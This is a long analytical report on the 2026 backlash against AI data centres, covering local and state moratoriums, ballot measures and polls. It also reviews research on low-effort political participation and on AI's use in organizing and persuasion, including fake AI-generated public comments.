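Few towns had a data centre to oppose when ChatGPT was released in 2022, so for most residents, response time is better measured from when they hear about a project. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (Engelfried, 2026) reports that news broke in April 2026 that four companies wanted to build at least five large data centres in Seattle, and that the city had a moratorium by mid-June. Activists had held public discussions about data centres the previous autumn, before anyone had announced a large project there, so they had supporters ready when the news came. Residents sent the city council more than 96,000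 emails, according to Truthout.

Opposition to data centres is also older than ChatGPT. In February 2021 Meta proposed a huge one on farmland outside Zeewolde, a Dutch town of about 22,000 people. The council approved it that December. Opponents then won the local elections, the Dutch Senate blocked the sale of state-owned land that Meta needed, and the company gave up in July 2022, 17 months after its proposal. The objections were about electricity, farmland and official secrecy, and would have applied equally to a data centre that wasn't used for AI.

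More than 300 American cities, towns and counties had banned or paused large data centres by July 2026, according to a count cited in *Community Backlash to AI Data Centers Is Growing Across the U.S.* (Shah, 2026). In the first three months of the year, developers delayed or cancelled 75 major projects worth over $130 billion, partly because of organized local opposition. Delayed projects may still go ahead, so that sum does not measure what opponents prevented. Opponents have also lost, as in Coweta County, where the board approved a project by three votes to two although more than 8,000 people had joined a Facebook group against it. In Pulaski County, Arkansas, officials announced a year-long moratorium, then found they had miscounted the votes and the measure had only eight of the ten it needed (Broadband Breakfast's *Arkansas County’s Data Center Moratorium Failed Over Vote Miscount*,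 2026).

### New York's moratorium

New York's one-year moratorium on data centres, the first statewide one, is an executive order, not a law. In May 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul told reporters she was "not talking about a flat-out moratorium". The legislature passed a moratorium bill in June. In July Hochul announced her own pause, then made it a centrepiece of her re-election campaign (WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026)).

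Governor Hochul's order bars New York State for up to a year from issuing environmental permits to new data centres that use more than 50 megawatts. Projects that already have permits can go ahead (Engadget, *New York enacts first US ban on data center construction*). The legislature's bill sets the threshold at 20 megawatts (WXXI News, *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium*, 2026). It also contains permanent rules, including separate electricity and water rates for data centres and a requirement that they use 90% renewable energy by 2040 (BTPM, *Push still on for more extensive data center legislation*, 2026). In late November, Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill, and she had until the end of the year to decide. Some activists had counted the bill as a victory in June.

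The state's main technology trade group, whose members include Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, first complained that twelve months was "far too long". By October it was supporting Hochul's approach over the bill. The pause costs the industry less in New York than it would elsewhere, because the largest data centres have mostly gone to other states, as WTOP News' *New York won’t build big data centers for a year* (2026) points out. Europe's halt on modified crops cost little for a similar reason. Still, New York had 30 applications pending, and Hochul changed her mind in two months.

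Legislatures have been slower. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it because it would have blocked a project in a town that had lost its mill. After the veto, campaigners elsewhere turned to ballot measures, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In Illinois, a 638-page bill on data centres' use of water and energy failed in the spring and stalled again in early December. When asked which issues remained, its sponsor said "everything" (CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026)). Environmental groups, the industry and trade unions were still negotiating over it. Unions do not always support these campaigns, because data centres employ many construction workers. The plumbers' and pipefitters' union said that New York's pause "kills good-paying union jobs".

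### The November and December votes

Voters in ten states decided 41 local data center measures on 3 November, 21 of them in Ohio, and the industry lost 40, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Only four measures had come to a vote by 11 August, according to Ballotpedia News (2026). Part of the increase is due to the calendar, because American towns hold many of their votes in November.

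The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, a town of about 800 people. Residents learned in September 2025 that Applied Digital planned a large data centre there, and construction began less than a month later. Michael Swartz, who led the opposition, needed 40 signatures for a ballot measure and collected 91 in three days. By the time of the vote, 14 months after the news, the mayor and the chamber of commerce were urging people to reject the measure, and about three-quarters of voters did. One councillor feared that if the measure passed, the company would try to remove its site from the town's boundaries and the town would lose the tax revenue (The Straits Times' *US midterms*). The opponents organized within days but were still too late, because the town already stood to lose revenue from the site.

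The election-day result was lopsided by every count, although published totals range from 33 to 45. The Free Press Journal reported that one tracker, Data Centers on the Ballot, had 33 restrictive measures passed or leading late that night, with about a dozen still uncounted. Those add up to about 45, which is the total the firm Redbud Consulting gave. Ballotpedia counted 41 for election day and 47 for the whole year. The trackers probably also differ in which measures they include, since Harwood's measure covered industrial projects in general and some other votes were only advisory. Sources also differ on the number of states, which Ruddock (2026) puts at thirteen in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*.

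Descriptions of what passed are less reliable. The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) reports in its headline that all ten states voted to ban data centres, but its text counts at least six outright local bans. One Kansas measure is a ten-year ban on facilities that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. Many others apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, or for a short period such as 180 days. State law often protects projects that officials have already approved.

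Across all the measures, 77% of voters opposed data centres, according to Mother Jones. This figure probably exaggerates opposition elsewhere, because more than half of the measures came from citizens' petitions, which people start where they are already angry, but national polls suggest that it doesn't exaggerate by much. The tally leaves out campaigns that never reached a ballot. A judge ruled that residents of Independence, Missouri, could not force a vote on tax breaks for a data centre, and campaigners in Joplin, in the same state, collected about 2,800 of the 5,000 signatures they needed.

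The industry did better in December. On 1 December, voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt, 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). The vote was on financing, so a defeat would not have directly stopped construction. The bonds were split between two measures, which brought the year's total to 46 of 49 measures decided against the industry. Hollis, Maine, was due to vote on 8 December on a 180-day moratorium, and Mandan, North Dakota, on 15 December on banning data centres that use 25 megawatts or more.

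Also on 1 December, the city council in Denton, Texas, paused new data centres for 90 days (CBS News' *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*), while Callaway County, Missouri, gave the AI company Crusoe a tax break to build one (KBIA's *Callaway County approves tax break for potential data center* (2026)).

### What the polls asked

| Poll (2026) | Question, as reported | Result | Reported by |
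|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | Support or oppose an AI data centre in your local area? | 71% opposed | Truthout |
| Reuters/Ipsos, June | Comfortable with a data centre nearby? | 14% comfortable | Shah |
| Heatmap, August | Support or oppose data centres in your community? | 75% opposed | The New Republic |
| Quinnipiac, September | Support or oppose a new data centre in your community? | 72% opposed | The Straits Times |
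| Quinnipiac, October, New York | Most important issue in choosing a governor? | 2% said AI data centres | WXXI News |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much did AI and data centres affect your vote for Congress? | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor | The Free Press Journal |

The first four polls had similar results. Local opposition is broad and crosses party lines. In the Gallup poll, only 53% opposed living near a nuclear power plant, which is remarkable given how long Americans have been fighting such plants.

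The last two results are compatible because they come from different questions. A voter can call five issues "major" and still choose the cost of living when allowed only one. In New York, 22% chose the economy and 19% the cost of living. A Marquette poll in Wisconsin likewise found strong opposition to data centres, but voters ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy as a concern. NBC's 56% also combines AI with data centres, and it includes anyone who voted for a candidate because they wanted more of either. So the polls show that a politician can gain by opposing a local data centre, but they are much weaker evidence that voters would punish one who did nothing about AI.

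Democrats who had called for pauses won the governorships of Texas, Georgia and Maine. In Georgia, Democrats also took control of the elected commission that regulates utilities, for the first time since 1996. Statewide races depend on many issues, so data centres do not explain all of these results. The industry's spending seems to have had little effect. Leading the Future, a political fund whose donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its affiliates spent millions on races, but Ruddock thinks they achieved little. Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, claims that the industry outspent local campaigns by about 100 to 1 on the ballot measures, but the group has an obvious interest in a high figure.

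In a CBS exit poll, the majority of voters thought AI would do more harm than good, and these voters opposed a local data centre. Those who thought AI would help society were more open to one. This suggests that opposition to data centres reflects views about AI as well as dislike of noise and high electricity bills. However, this is a correlation, and a fight over a data centre may also turn people against AI.

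### Which arguments move people to act

Social Change Lab, a research group that studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 people to read different arguments against AI and measured how willing they were to act. The eleven arguments covered harms such as environmental damage, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and human extinction. According to the lab's account in Truthout, arguments about the environment made people most willing to act. Job losses, the harm people mention most often without prompting, ranked much lower, and extinction ranked last. Willingness to act was more closely associated with anger than with fear or anxiety.

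The low rank of job losses is the most useful result because it separates what people worry about from what they would act on. A data centre has an address, an owner and a planning hearing on a known date, while someone who fears for their job has no equivalent place to go. The lab also points to how tangible data centres are, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

These results call for caution because people who say they are willing to act often don't. The lab's article also gives the ranking but not the size of the differences. If extinction scored only slightly below the environment, the order would be weak guidance for campaigners. The result about anger is weaker still, because the lab randomized the arguments but not the emotions. The article is also addressed to climate organizers and their funders, for whom this was a welcome finding.

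If the ranking holds up, it is a problem for anyone mainly concerned about people's loss of influence, because a company can answer the argument that best attracts supporters without changing anything about AI. In 2022, campaigners in Uruguay went to court to find out what Google was planning and learned that its data centre would use two million gallons of drinking water a day. Google made the project smaller and dropped water cooling, which protected the water supply as the campaign had asked, and went ahead.

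### Faster and slower routes

Local councils and governors have acted within about two months when they wanted to. Laws about AI have taken longer, and lobbyists have had more success influencing them. In 2024 Meta's AI system generated false sexual harassment allegations against several New York legislators. Two of them wrote a bill requiring AI platforms to warn users that answers may be inaccurate, which ChatGPT already does. The bill passed almost unanimously in 2026. Trade groups representing OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it, and Governor Hochul vetoed it on 20 November, saying it was too broad and might violate free-speech protections (WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026)). Four days later she signed a five-year ban on toys with AI chatbots, according to WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself*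 (2026). The ban does limit AI, but it only protects children from one kind of product, which few companies depend on.

AI developers, such as those that paused training in 2026, can move faster than any of these bodies because they don't need anyone else's agreement. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses, so opponents can't rely on such a pause as they could on a law.

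China has come closest to restricting delegation directly. According to the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey in The Korea Times, a court ruled in late April 2026 that an AI firm could not legally dismiss an employee just because it had automated his role. Soon afterwards, a mass failure of robotaxis in Wuhan reportedly led regulators to stop issuing new licences for self-driving vehicles nationwide. The city's cab drivers had long petitioned the authorities to slow the technology down, apparently without getting a national halt. The visible breakdown produced one quickly, which fits the pattern of the thalidomide and Triangle cases.

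Frey thinks China is cautious because its safety net is thin, so workers who lose their jobs to AI could become a political danger. China's public social spending is about 10% of national income, less than half the average for rich countries. This explanation is plausible, though Frey is also arguing for stronger welfare states. A single ruling also doesn't necessarily bind other Chinese courts. In Germany, by contrast, the Hamburg Labour Court rejected a similar demand from a works council, a body elected by a company's staff. The council wanted the employer to bar staff from using ChatGPT.

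### Whether fewer data centres would mean less delegation

Nearly everything American opponents of AI have won so far concerns land, electricity and water. These reforms protect people who live near data centres, and a recent study in *Nature Energy* found that the energy costs of data centres fall hardest on poorer rural households. But the reforms leave employers and officials as free as before to delegate decisions to AI. A town that bans data centres does not stop its own hospital, bank or school from doing so, because the computers can be anywhere.

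Restrictions on data centres could slow AI-driven change, because limiting computing power slows whatever companies build with it, including the systems that would replace workers. People in the industry take this seriously. MultiState's *AI Infrastructure Faces Growing Threats from Ballot Measures* (2026) calls data centres "the physical backbone" of AI and warns that restrictions could have a substantial effect on AI capacity. Opponents don't need to agree about AI to have this effect, since a farmer worried about a well running dry and an activist who fears superintelligent machines can vote for the same 25-megawatt cap.

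The time gained depends on whether the restrictions remove some capacity once or keep slowing its growth. Suppose the computing power available for AI doubles every year, and local refusals permanently remove a fifth of it. The industry would then reach each level about four months later, and the delay would never get longer. If refusals instead stretched the doubling time from 12 months to 18, there would be half as much computing power after three years as there would have been without them, and a quarter as much after six. Only the second kind of restriction would give a slow countermovement much more time, and it would have to hold across most of the places where companies want to build.

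So far the restrictions look like the first kind at most. Analysts expect projects to shift between states, and counties like Callaway are still competing for them. A partial pause can also fail, as it did in Ireland. In 2021 the country's grid operator stopped connecting new data centres around Dublin for fear of blackouts, and the pause lasted until December 2025. Data centres still used 23% of Ireland's electricity in 2025, up from 5% a decade earlier. Scarcity would also make existing data centres more valuable, which rewards the companies that built first. If computing power became expensive, companies would presumably give up the least profitable uses first, so free chatbots might suffer well before the software that replaces paid staff.

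Texas will be a better test than New York. It accounts for about a quarter of the American data-centre capacity due to open by 2030, and its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, has called for an immediate moratorium until the state has stricter rules. A pause there would affect far more computing power and show how easily companies can build elsewhere.

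## Experiments and field studies of low-cost participation

Opponents of AI can sign a petition or email a council in seconds, which should shorten the organizing part of the response lag. Studies of Russia and Africa suggest that easier communication can lead more people to join protests under some conditions. The evidence on whether small online acts lead to larger commitments is mixed, and few researchers have tested whether such participation changes laws.

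### Olson's free-rider problem

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that large groups often fail to pursue an interest that all their members share. A law protecting a million office workers covers those who ignored the campaign for it as well as those who joined, so each worker can leave the effort to others. Small groups do better because each member gains more from success and the others notice when someone doesn't help. Olson thought a large group usually had to require people to join or offer members something outsiders couldn't have, such as legal help from a union.

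Suppose a law would be worth $2,000 to each worker, and one more letter to a legislator raises the law's chance of passing by one in a million. A worker who writes that letter has an expected gain of a fifth of a cent. If the worker's time is worth $20 an hour, a 15-minute letter costs $5, while a five-second click costs about three cents.

By this calculation, even the click isn't worth making. But people also take part because they enjoy it, think they ought to, or want their friends to see them do it. Someone needs only three cents' worth of such motives to click, compared with five dollars' worth to write. Making participation easier should therefore lead more people to act, but it doesn't remove the free-rider problem, because people can still leave work such as a year of negotiating with an employer to someone else as easily as they could in 1965.

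### What a letter tells an official

In the 1990s, the political scientist Susanne Lohmann developed a theory that implies a drawback to participation that involves little effort or risk. Officials often don't know how many people a policy hurts, so they look at who acts. This works best when acting takes enough effort or risk that people without real commitment would not do it. Lohmann applied the theory to the Monday demonstrations in Leipzig in 1989. About 70,000 people marched on 9 October, when many feared that the security forces would shoot. A crowd that large could not consist only of habitual dissidents, so it showed other East Germans how widely people rejected the regime.

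Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that a new AI system has harmed a given resident. If 60% of harmed residents and 10% of unharmed residents write to complain, the chance that a letter comes from a harmed resident is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or 86%. If writing becomes so easy that 90% of harmed residents and 60% of unharmed residents do it, the chance falls to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%.

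The total number of letters also becomes harder to interpret, as this example of a town with 1,000 residents shows:

| | Letters if 200 are affected | Letters if 400 are affected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing takes effort (60% and 10% write) | 200 | 300 | 50% |
| Writing is easy (90% and 60% write) | 660 | 720 | 9% |

When writing is easy, an official gets far more mail but could easily miss that the number of affected people has doubled. Seattle's council had a similar problem when it received more than 96,000 emails about data centres. Councillors could learn more from those emails if they knew how many of the senders had also come to a hearing. AI that writes a different letter for each sender could make this problem worse.

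Making participation harder isn't always better, though. If only 6% of affected people and 1% of unaffected people wrote, each letter would still be 86% likely to come from an affected person, but nearly all the affected people would stay silent. It also favors people with spare time. A retired homeowner can attend a weekday afternoon hearing more easily than a warehouse worker on shift, even if the worker has more to lose.

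Easy participation has one advantage for the official, who can learn more from people's silence. In the example, someone who doesn't write has a 31% chance of being affected when writing takes effort, but a 20% chance when it is easy. This assumes that people know there is something to write about.

### Whether small acts lead to larger ones

Officials may learn little from a click, but it could still help a movement if the person who clicked later came to a meeting. Psychologists have found evidence that a small first act can make people either more or less likely to take a larger one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported an experiment in which they asked Californian householders to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. Only 17% of those not contacted before agreed, compared with nearly half of those who had signed a petition about two weeks earlier. Later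 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, found a much smaller average effect.

Someone who has done one good deed may feel excused from the next. In 2015, Irene Blanken and colleagues pooled 91 studies of this "moral licensing" and estimated a modest effect of about 0.31 standard deviations. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, so estimates from the literature are probably too high.

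Critics who expect the second effect call low-cost participation "slacktivism". *Slacktivism or Commitment* (Moussaoui et al., 2022) defines it as low-cost, low-risk support with almost no impact on the cause. That definition assumes that the support has little effect, which is part of what researchers need to test.

Kristofferson, White and Peloza (2014), in *The Nature of Slacktivism*, argue that the effect of a small first act of support on later help depends on whether other people can see that act. In one experiment at a Canadian university, they gave some passers-by a poppy, the symbol of remembrance for dead soldiers, to wear on their coats. They gave others a poppy in an envelope and a third group none. Someone further along then asked them all to donate to veterans. People with a poppy in an envelope gave more than twice as much on average as people who wore one.

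Kristofferson and colleagues explain the difference between public and private support by two motives. People who show their support publicly have already made a good impression, so they have less reason to do more. People who show it privately have no one else to impress, and afterwards want to act in line with their values. The difference also depended on how closely people's values matched the cause and how connected they felt to it.

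Public support reduced later help compared with private support, not compared with doing nothing, a detail that retellings often leave out. People who wore a poppy gave no less than those who had never received one. A campaign that gets a million people to display a badge may gain few volunteers from it, but this experiment gives little reason to think it would lose any. The experiment also measured only donations of small change, requested within minutes of the first request, so it doesn't show what a movement needs to know, which is what its supporters will do next year.

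In a 2013 study by Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh, people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity afterwards, while people who declined to sign gave more to an unrelated one. But the signers had chosen to sign, so they may have cared more about the cause from the start.

The broader survey evidence mildly supports the same conclusion. Shelley Boulianne's 2015 meta-analysis of 36 studies found that over 80% of the estimated relationships between social media use and civic or political participation were positive, but only about half were statistically significant. Studies that followed the same people over time were less likely to find a clear positive link. People who are active online tend to be active offline too, which counts against the idea that online activity replaces offline activity on a large scale. But much of the link could exist because people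 who like politics are active in both places.

### The Save Darfur campaign on Facebook

The best-known data on weak online commitment come from a Facebook group about the atrocities in Darfur, in western Sudan. Lewis, Gray and Meierhenrich (2014), in *The Structure of Online Activism*, had complete records of donations and recruitment by its 1.2 million members. They found that 99.76% never donated through the group and 72.19% never recruited anyone, and argued that Facebook had "conjured an illusion of activism".

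The donation figures support that view better than the recruitment figures. Only about 2,900 members gave money, but more than 330,000 persuaded at least one other person to join. That is a large number of recruiters for any cause, even if most of the people they brought in did little.

The records also cover only activity on Facebook, so they could miss a member who sent a cheque to an aid agency or went to a rally. Philanthropy Daily (2014) quotes a newspaper report that makes the same qualification and dates the group's growth to between 2007 and 2010. More importantly, there is no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell from Lewis and colleagues' records whether the campaign helped or harmed the cause. It did little harm and gained 2,900 donors if most members would otherwise have done nothing for Darfur, but it did harm if joining satisfied people who would otherwise have marched.

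### VK and the Russian protests of 2011

Places with many social media users may also be younger, richer or more political, so simply comparing them with places that have fewer users can't show whether social media causes protest. *Social Media and Protest Participation* (Enikolopov, Makarin and Petrova, 2020) addresses this problem by using the history of VK, Russia's dominant social network.

Pavel Durov created VK in 2006 as a student at Saint Petersburg State University. At first people could join only by invitation through a student forum, so most early users were Durov's fellow students, followed by their friends and relatives back home. Cities that happened to send more students to the university in Durov's years got VK sooner and still had more users in 2011. Enikolopov and colleagues used the number of students from each city in Durov's five-year cohort to predict VK use. Because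 some cities always send more students to Saint Petersburg, the researchers adjusted for the number in slightly older and younger cohorts. The remaining differences between cities in the size of Durov's cohort should be close to random.

In December 2011, Russians protested against fraud in a parliamentary election. On the first weekend, protests took place in about 13% of the 625 cities studied. According to the corrected estimates, a 10% increase in a city's VK users raised the chance of a protest by about 4 percentage points and the number of protesters by about 18%. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1.5 to 11 points and 1% to 62%. The estimate for the number of protesters reflects both larger protests and protests in cities that would otherwise have had none.

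The later summary *Social media and protest participation* (2023) describes several checks. VK use in 2011 did not predict which cities had protested before VK existed, whether at the end of the Soviet Union, during the labour disputes of 1997 to 2002 or in 2005. When the researchers repeated the first step with students from more than 60 other universities, Durov's cohort still stood out.

VK seems to have aided protests by helping people coordinate rather than by turning them against the government. If anything, support for the government was higher where VK had spread further. But activists set up VK groups to share practical details in almost every city that had a protest, and protests were smaller where users were more evenly divided between VK and Facebook. This fits Olson's theory well, since the discontent already existed and the network made it easier to act on.

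The study also needed a substantial correction. Enikolopov and colleagues' *Online Corrigendum to "Social Media and Protest Participation"* (2023) reports that 58 of the 625 cities had the wrong coordinates, which distorted the controls for each city's straight-line distance to Moscow and to Saint Petersburg. With the right coordinates, the number of students in Durov's cohort barely predicted VK use. The F statistic, a measure of the prediction's strength that researchers usually want to be around 10 or higher, fell from 11 to 0.7.

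Enikolopov and colleagues blamed the almost perfect correlation between the two corrected distances, which makes their effects hard to separate. When they replaced these with driving distances, which they argue better reflect how students travelled, the F statistic rose to 14.4. They also showed that the original results returned if they used only one distance or added random noise to one of the two.

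This defence is reasonable but not conclusive. Adding noise to a control variable also weakens it as a control, so the results would return even if the distances had been removing a real bias. In the corrected model both distances predicted VK use quite precisely, which would be unusual if correlation between them were the whole problem. The number of Durov-cohort students predicted protest whichever distances the researchers used, but the evidence that VK was the reason depends on that choice. The preferred estimate of VK's effect on the chance of a protest is also eight times as large as the simple correlation between VK use and protest, so the true effect may well be positive but smaller than that estimate.

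### Mobile phones in Africa

Manacorda and Tesei (2020), in *Liberation Technology*, studied protests across Africa as mobile phone coverage spread. An earlier version of the paper says the data run from 1998 to 2012. The data divide the continent into small areas, so the researchers could compare places within the same country that got a signal at different times.

Phone companies may have expanded first into places that were already becoming more restless, so Manacorda and Tesei also used differences in coverage caused by lightning. Lightning damages antennas and makes a network more expensive to run, so coverage spread more slowly where strikes were common. These differences are less likely to reflect local politics because companies can't choose where lightning strikes. The method would fail if areas with frequent lightning reacted differently to economic trouble for a reason other than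 phone coverage, such as the crops they grow.

Manacorda and Tesei found that phones increased protest only during economic downturns, when, they reason, people have more to complain about and less to lose by missing a day's work. Phones made people respond more strongly to the state of the economy and to whether their neighbours were protesting. Better reporting could explain part of the result, since journalists hear of more protests where people have phones. But that should happen in good years too, and the researchers also used surveys that asked people whether they had protested.

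If the same applies to AI, making it easier to organize would do little while most people who fear for their jobs still have them. It would matter much more in a recession that people blamed on AI, when many would have both a grievance and free time. By then, employers might already have delegated much of the work to AI.

### How few online petitions take off

Helen Margetts, a political scientist at Oxford, Taha Yasseri and Scott Hale followed every signature on about 20,000 petitions to the British government. Over 99% failed to reach the 10,000 signatures needed for an official response. Only 0.1%, or about 20 petitions, reached the 100,000 needed to be considered for debate in Parliament. On the White House's petition site, 0.7% of about 1,800 petitions got enough signatures to require a reply.

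The successful petitions grew immediately. On average, a petition's ability to attract new signatures almost disappeared within 10 hours in Britain and 30 hours in the United States, and its outcome was nearly certain after a day or two. This is much faster than the Chartists, who took months to collect their signatures by hand. But a movement can't plan on growing this fast, because hardly anyone can predict which petition will grow quickly.

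A petition's success depends partly on chance. Arnout van de Rijt and colleagues gave a dozen signatures each to a random half of 200 new Change.org petitions. About two-thirds of those petitions then attracted further signatures, compared with about half of the others. So a petition can fail because few people saw it in its first hours, and an official who concluded that nobody cared would often be wrong.

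### Turnout, commitment and policy

These findings do not combine into an estimate of how low-effort participation affects reform, because they measure different things. The VK and mobile phone studies measure how many people act, while the poppy experiment and the Darfur records measure how much people give after a small first step. Neither measures whether a government changed its policy, and a tool can increase turnout without changing how much people give or what a government does. In Russia, for example, the disputed election result stood, and Vladimir Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

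A few studies do measure effects on policymaking. Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole randomly chose which Michigan legislators would receive phone calls from constituents about a bill against bullying in schools. Those who received calls were about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. Andreas Madestam and colleagues used differences in rainfall to study the conservative Tea Party rallies of 15 April 2009. Fewer people attended where it rained, and members of Congress from those districts later voted less conservatively than those from dry districts.

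Both results suggest that participation can influence legislators, but a phone call or an afternoon at a rally takes more effort than a click. The Michigan callers also had a bill ready for a vote, which opponents of delegation to AI mostly lack. A more useful experiment would randomly assign legislators to receive either thousands of one-click emails or a few dozen personal calls about the same AI bill, then compare their votes. If the calls had more effect, a movement short of time should recruit a few committed people rather than collect signatures.

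## AI as an organizing tool for movements and their opponents

AI can write thousands of different letters to a legislator, look up how that legislator has voted, and chat with people who might sign. This should shorten the time movements need to organize. But companies and governments have the same tools, and researchers have not yet shown that AI helps movements win.

### Which parts of a campaign get cheaper

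The Nonviolent Action Lab brought together activists, social scientists and technologists in December 2024 and December 2025 to discuss how movements could use AI. This table draws on its two workshop reports, though where to put each item is partly a matter of judgment.

| Task | What AI makes cheaper | What still takes trust or time |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Going through laws, news and video | Local knowledge, and checking for invented facts |
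| Drafting | Letters, leaflets and speeches | Agreeing on what the group wants |
| Translation | Versions in major languages | Less common languages, and a messenger people believe |
| Recruitment | First conversations and reminders | Getting people to come back next year |
| Coordination | Schedules, and summaries of feedback | Settling disputes and training organizers |
| Negotiation | Rehearsing, and predicting the other side's response | Representatives whose word the members will accept |

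Chenoweth's report on the first workshop gives the best example, in which Russian activists used AI for research. They used it to scan millions of hours of video from polling stations in the 2018 presidential election. An algorithm counted the people who entered, voted and left, and flagged unusual movements near the ballot boxes. This helped the activists identify likely ballot stuffing in far more video than volunteers could have watched. The government then stopped releasing election footage, so the method may have worked only once.

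AI has also helped with outreach. Chenoweth, Cebul and Lian (2026), in *AI for Democracy Movements*, report that many people responded well to organizers' chatbots even when they knew they weren't talking to a person. The organizers suspected that people liked getting a reply to what they had said, which a mass email can't give. The effect may fade once every campaign uses chatbots.

People learn to organize by doing routine work, so a movement that automates its phone lists and minutes could end up with fewer experienced organizers. Tufekci has a similar fear about crowds that gather through social media. AI can also help a group rehearse a negotiation, but it can't supply agreed representatives, which the protesters in Gezi Park lacked.

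Both reports argue that movements adopt AI too slowly. Chenoweth thinks campaigns now succeed less often partly because autocratic governments have captured most of the benefits of new technology, and that their advantage may grow if movements wait. Most participants at the second workshop thought that rejecting AI entirely would hurt movements, because governments and corporations already use it for surveillance and persuasion. They also found that events had made some of their views from a year earlier outdated.

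The argument is plausible, but neither report gives figures for how many movements use AI or compares them with movements that don't. People who attend a workshop on AI for activists probably view AI more favorably than most activists do. The obstacles they list include internet shutdowns, cost, weak support for less common languages and distrust of technology companies. Slow adoption can be sensible where the police might obtain plans that a group has typed into a chatbot. A group that campaigns against AI also risks looking hypocritical if it relies on AI.

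### AI-written letters to American legislators

In 2020 the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner tested whether state legislators would answer letters written by AI. They describe the experiment in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters on six issues, and GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, wrote new letters based on them. Kreps and Kriner then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 legislators, choosing at random who got which kind.

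Legislators answered the AI letters almost as often as the students' letters, with an overall difference of about two percentage points. Response rates were virtually identical on gun control and health policy. The AI letters got slightly more replies on education, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Their response rate was about four points lower on policing, reproductive rights and taxes.

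A reply is weak evidence of influence. It suggests that the office didn't discard the letter, but an office that sends everyone the same standard answer would produce equal response rates even if no one read the letters closely. The Michigan study of phone calls about a bullying bill measured support for the bill, which is much closer to what a movement wants to know.

The results also date from 2020 and involve GPT-3, which made mistakes that showed a machine was writing, such as a letter from "Rebecca Johnson", who described herself as a single father. Current models rarely make such mistakes, which should narrow the gap in replies between AI-written and human-written emails. But legislators now have more reason to suspect that a machine has written to them than they did in 2020, so they may have become less willing to answer any email from a stranger.

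### Persuading people to give and to sign

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with professional fundraisers. They recruited 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Participants chatted by text, typically for about ten minutes, with either a canvasser or the AI model Claude Opus 4.6. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Everyone could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

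Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. People who talked to AI were 6 percentage points more likely to give something than those who talked to a canvasser, and the donors among them gave about 13 pence more. Four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and detected no effect of either kind of conversation.

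Three other experiments in the same study measured opinions on British policy, and AI was more persuasive than every group of people it faced, including champion debaters. This seems to be mostly because it supplied more information. Its replies averaged 294 words and came within a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. The advantage might therefore shrink in a spoken conversation, though nobody tested that. Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so a movement that relies on such a chatbot has to check the facts itself.

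*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which talking to AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. There was no correlation between how well AI changed people's attitudes and how well it got them to act. A movement that tests its messages by asking people what they think could therefore choose ones that are less effective at getting people to act.

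For recruitment, these results suggest that AI can get many people to take a small first step. Suppose a group's chatbot talks to 10,000 people and gains 2,000 signatures. If one signer in a hundred later comes to a meeting, the group gets 20 new people, and an organizer still has to give them a reason to return. Even 10,000 conversations may be optimistic, because the participants in these studies had agreed to take part, and few people would give an unknown chatbot ten minutes for nothing. The participants were also talking to strangers, while people often join a union because a colleague they trust asks them to.

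### Fake comments in public consultations

In June 2025 the air quality agency for the Los Angeles region was considering fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters. It received more than 20,000 emails opposing the plan, though it usually gets only a handful of comments on an item. The agency's board rejected the plan seven to five. A public affairs consultant had run the campaign through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered" advocacy platform.

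The article that revealed this appears in GovTech as *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, but its text says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. CiviClick denies fabricating messages or sending them without consent. It's also unclear whether the emails affected the vote. People inside the agency thought they had influenced the board, but almost 40 local governments also opposed the plan, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue.

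| Consultation | Comments in question | What checks found | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles region, gas appliances, 2025 | over 20,000 against | 3 of the 5 people who answered denied writing | Agency considers requiring proof that a human sent each comment |
| San Francisco Bay Area, clean air rules | dozens against | 10 residents denied writing | Lawmakers ask the attorney general to investigate |
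| US Labor Department, retirement savings, 2026 | 12,000 in favour | Five templates, some signed with dead people's names | None reported |
| New Mexico, data centre permits, 2026 | over 17,500 in total | About 42 possibly fraudulent | State attorney general opens an investigation; agency adds confirmation emails |

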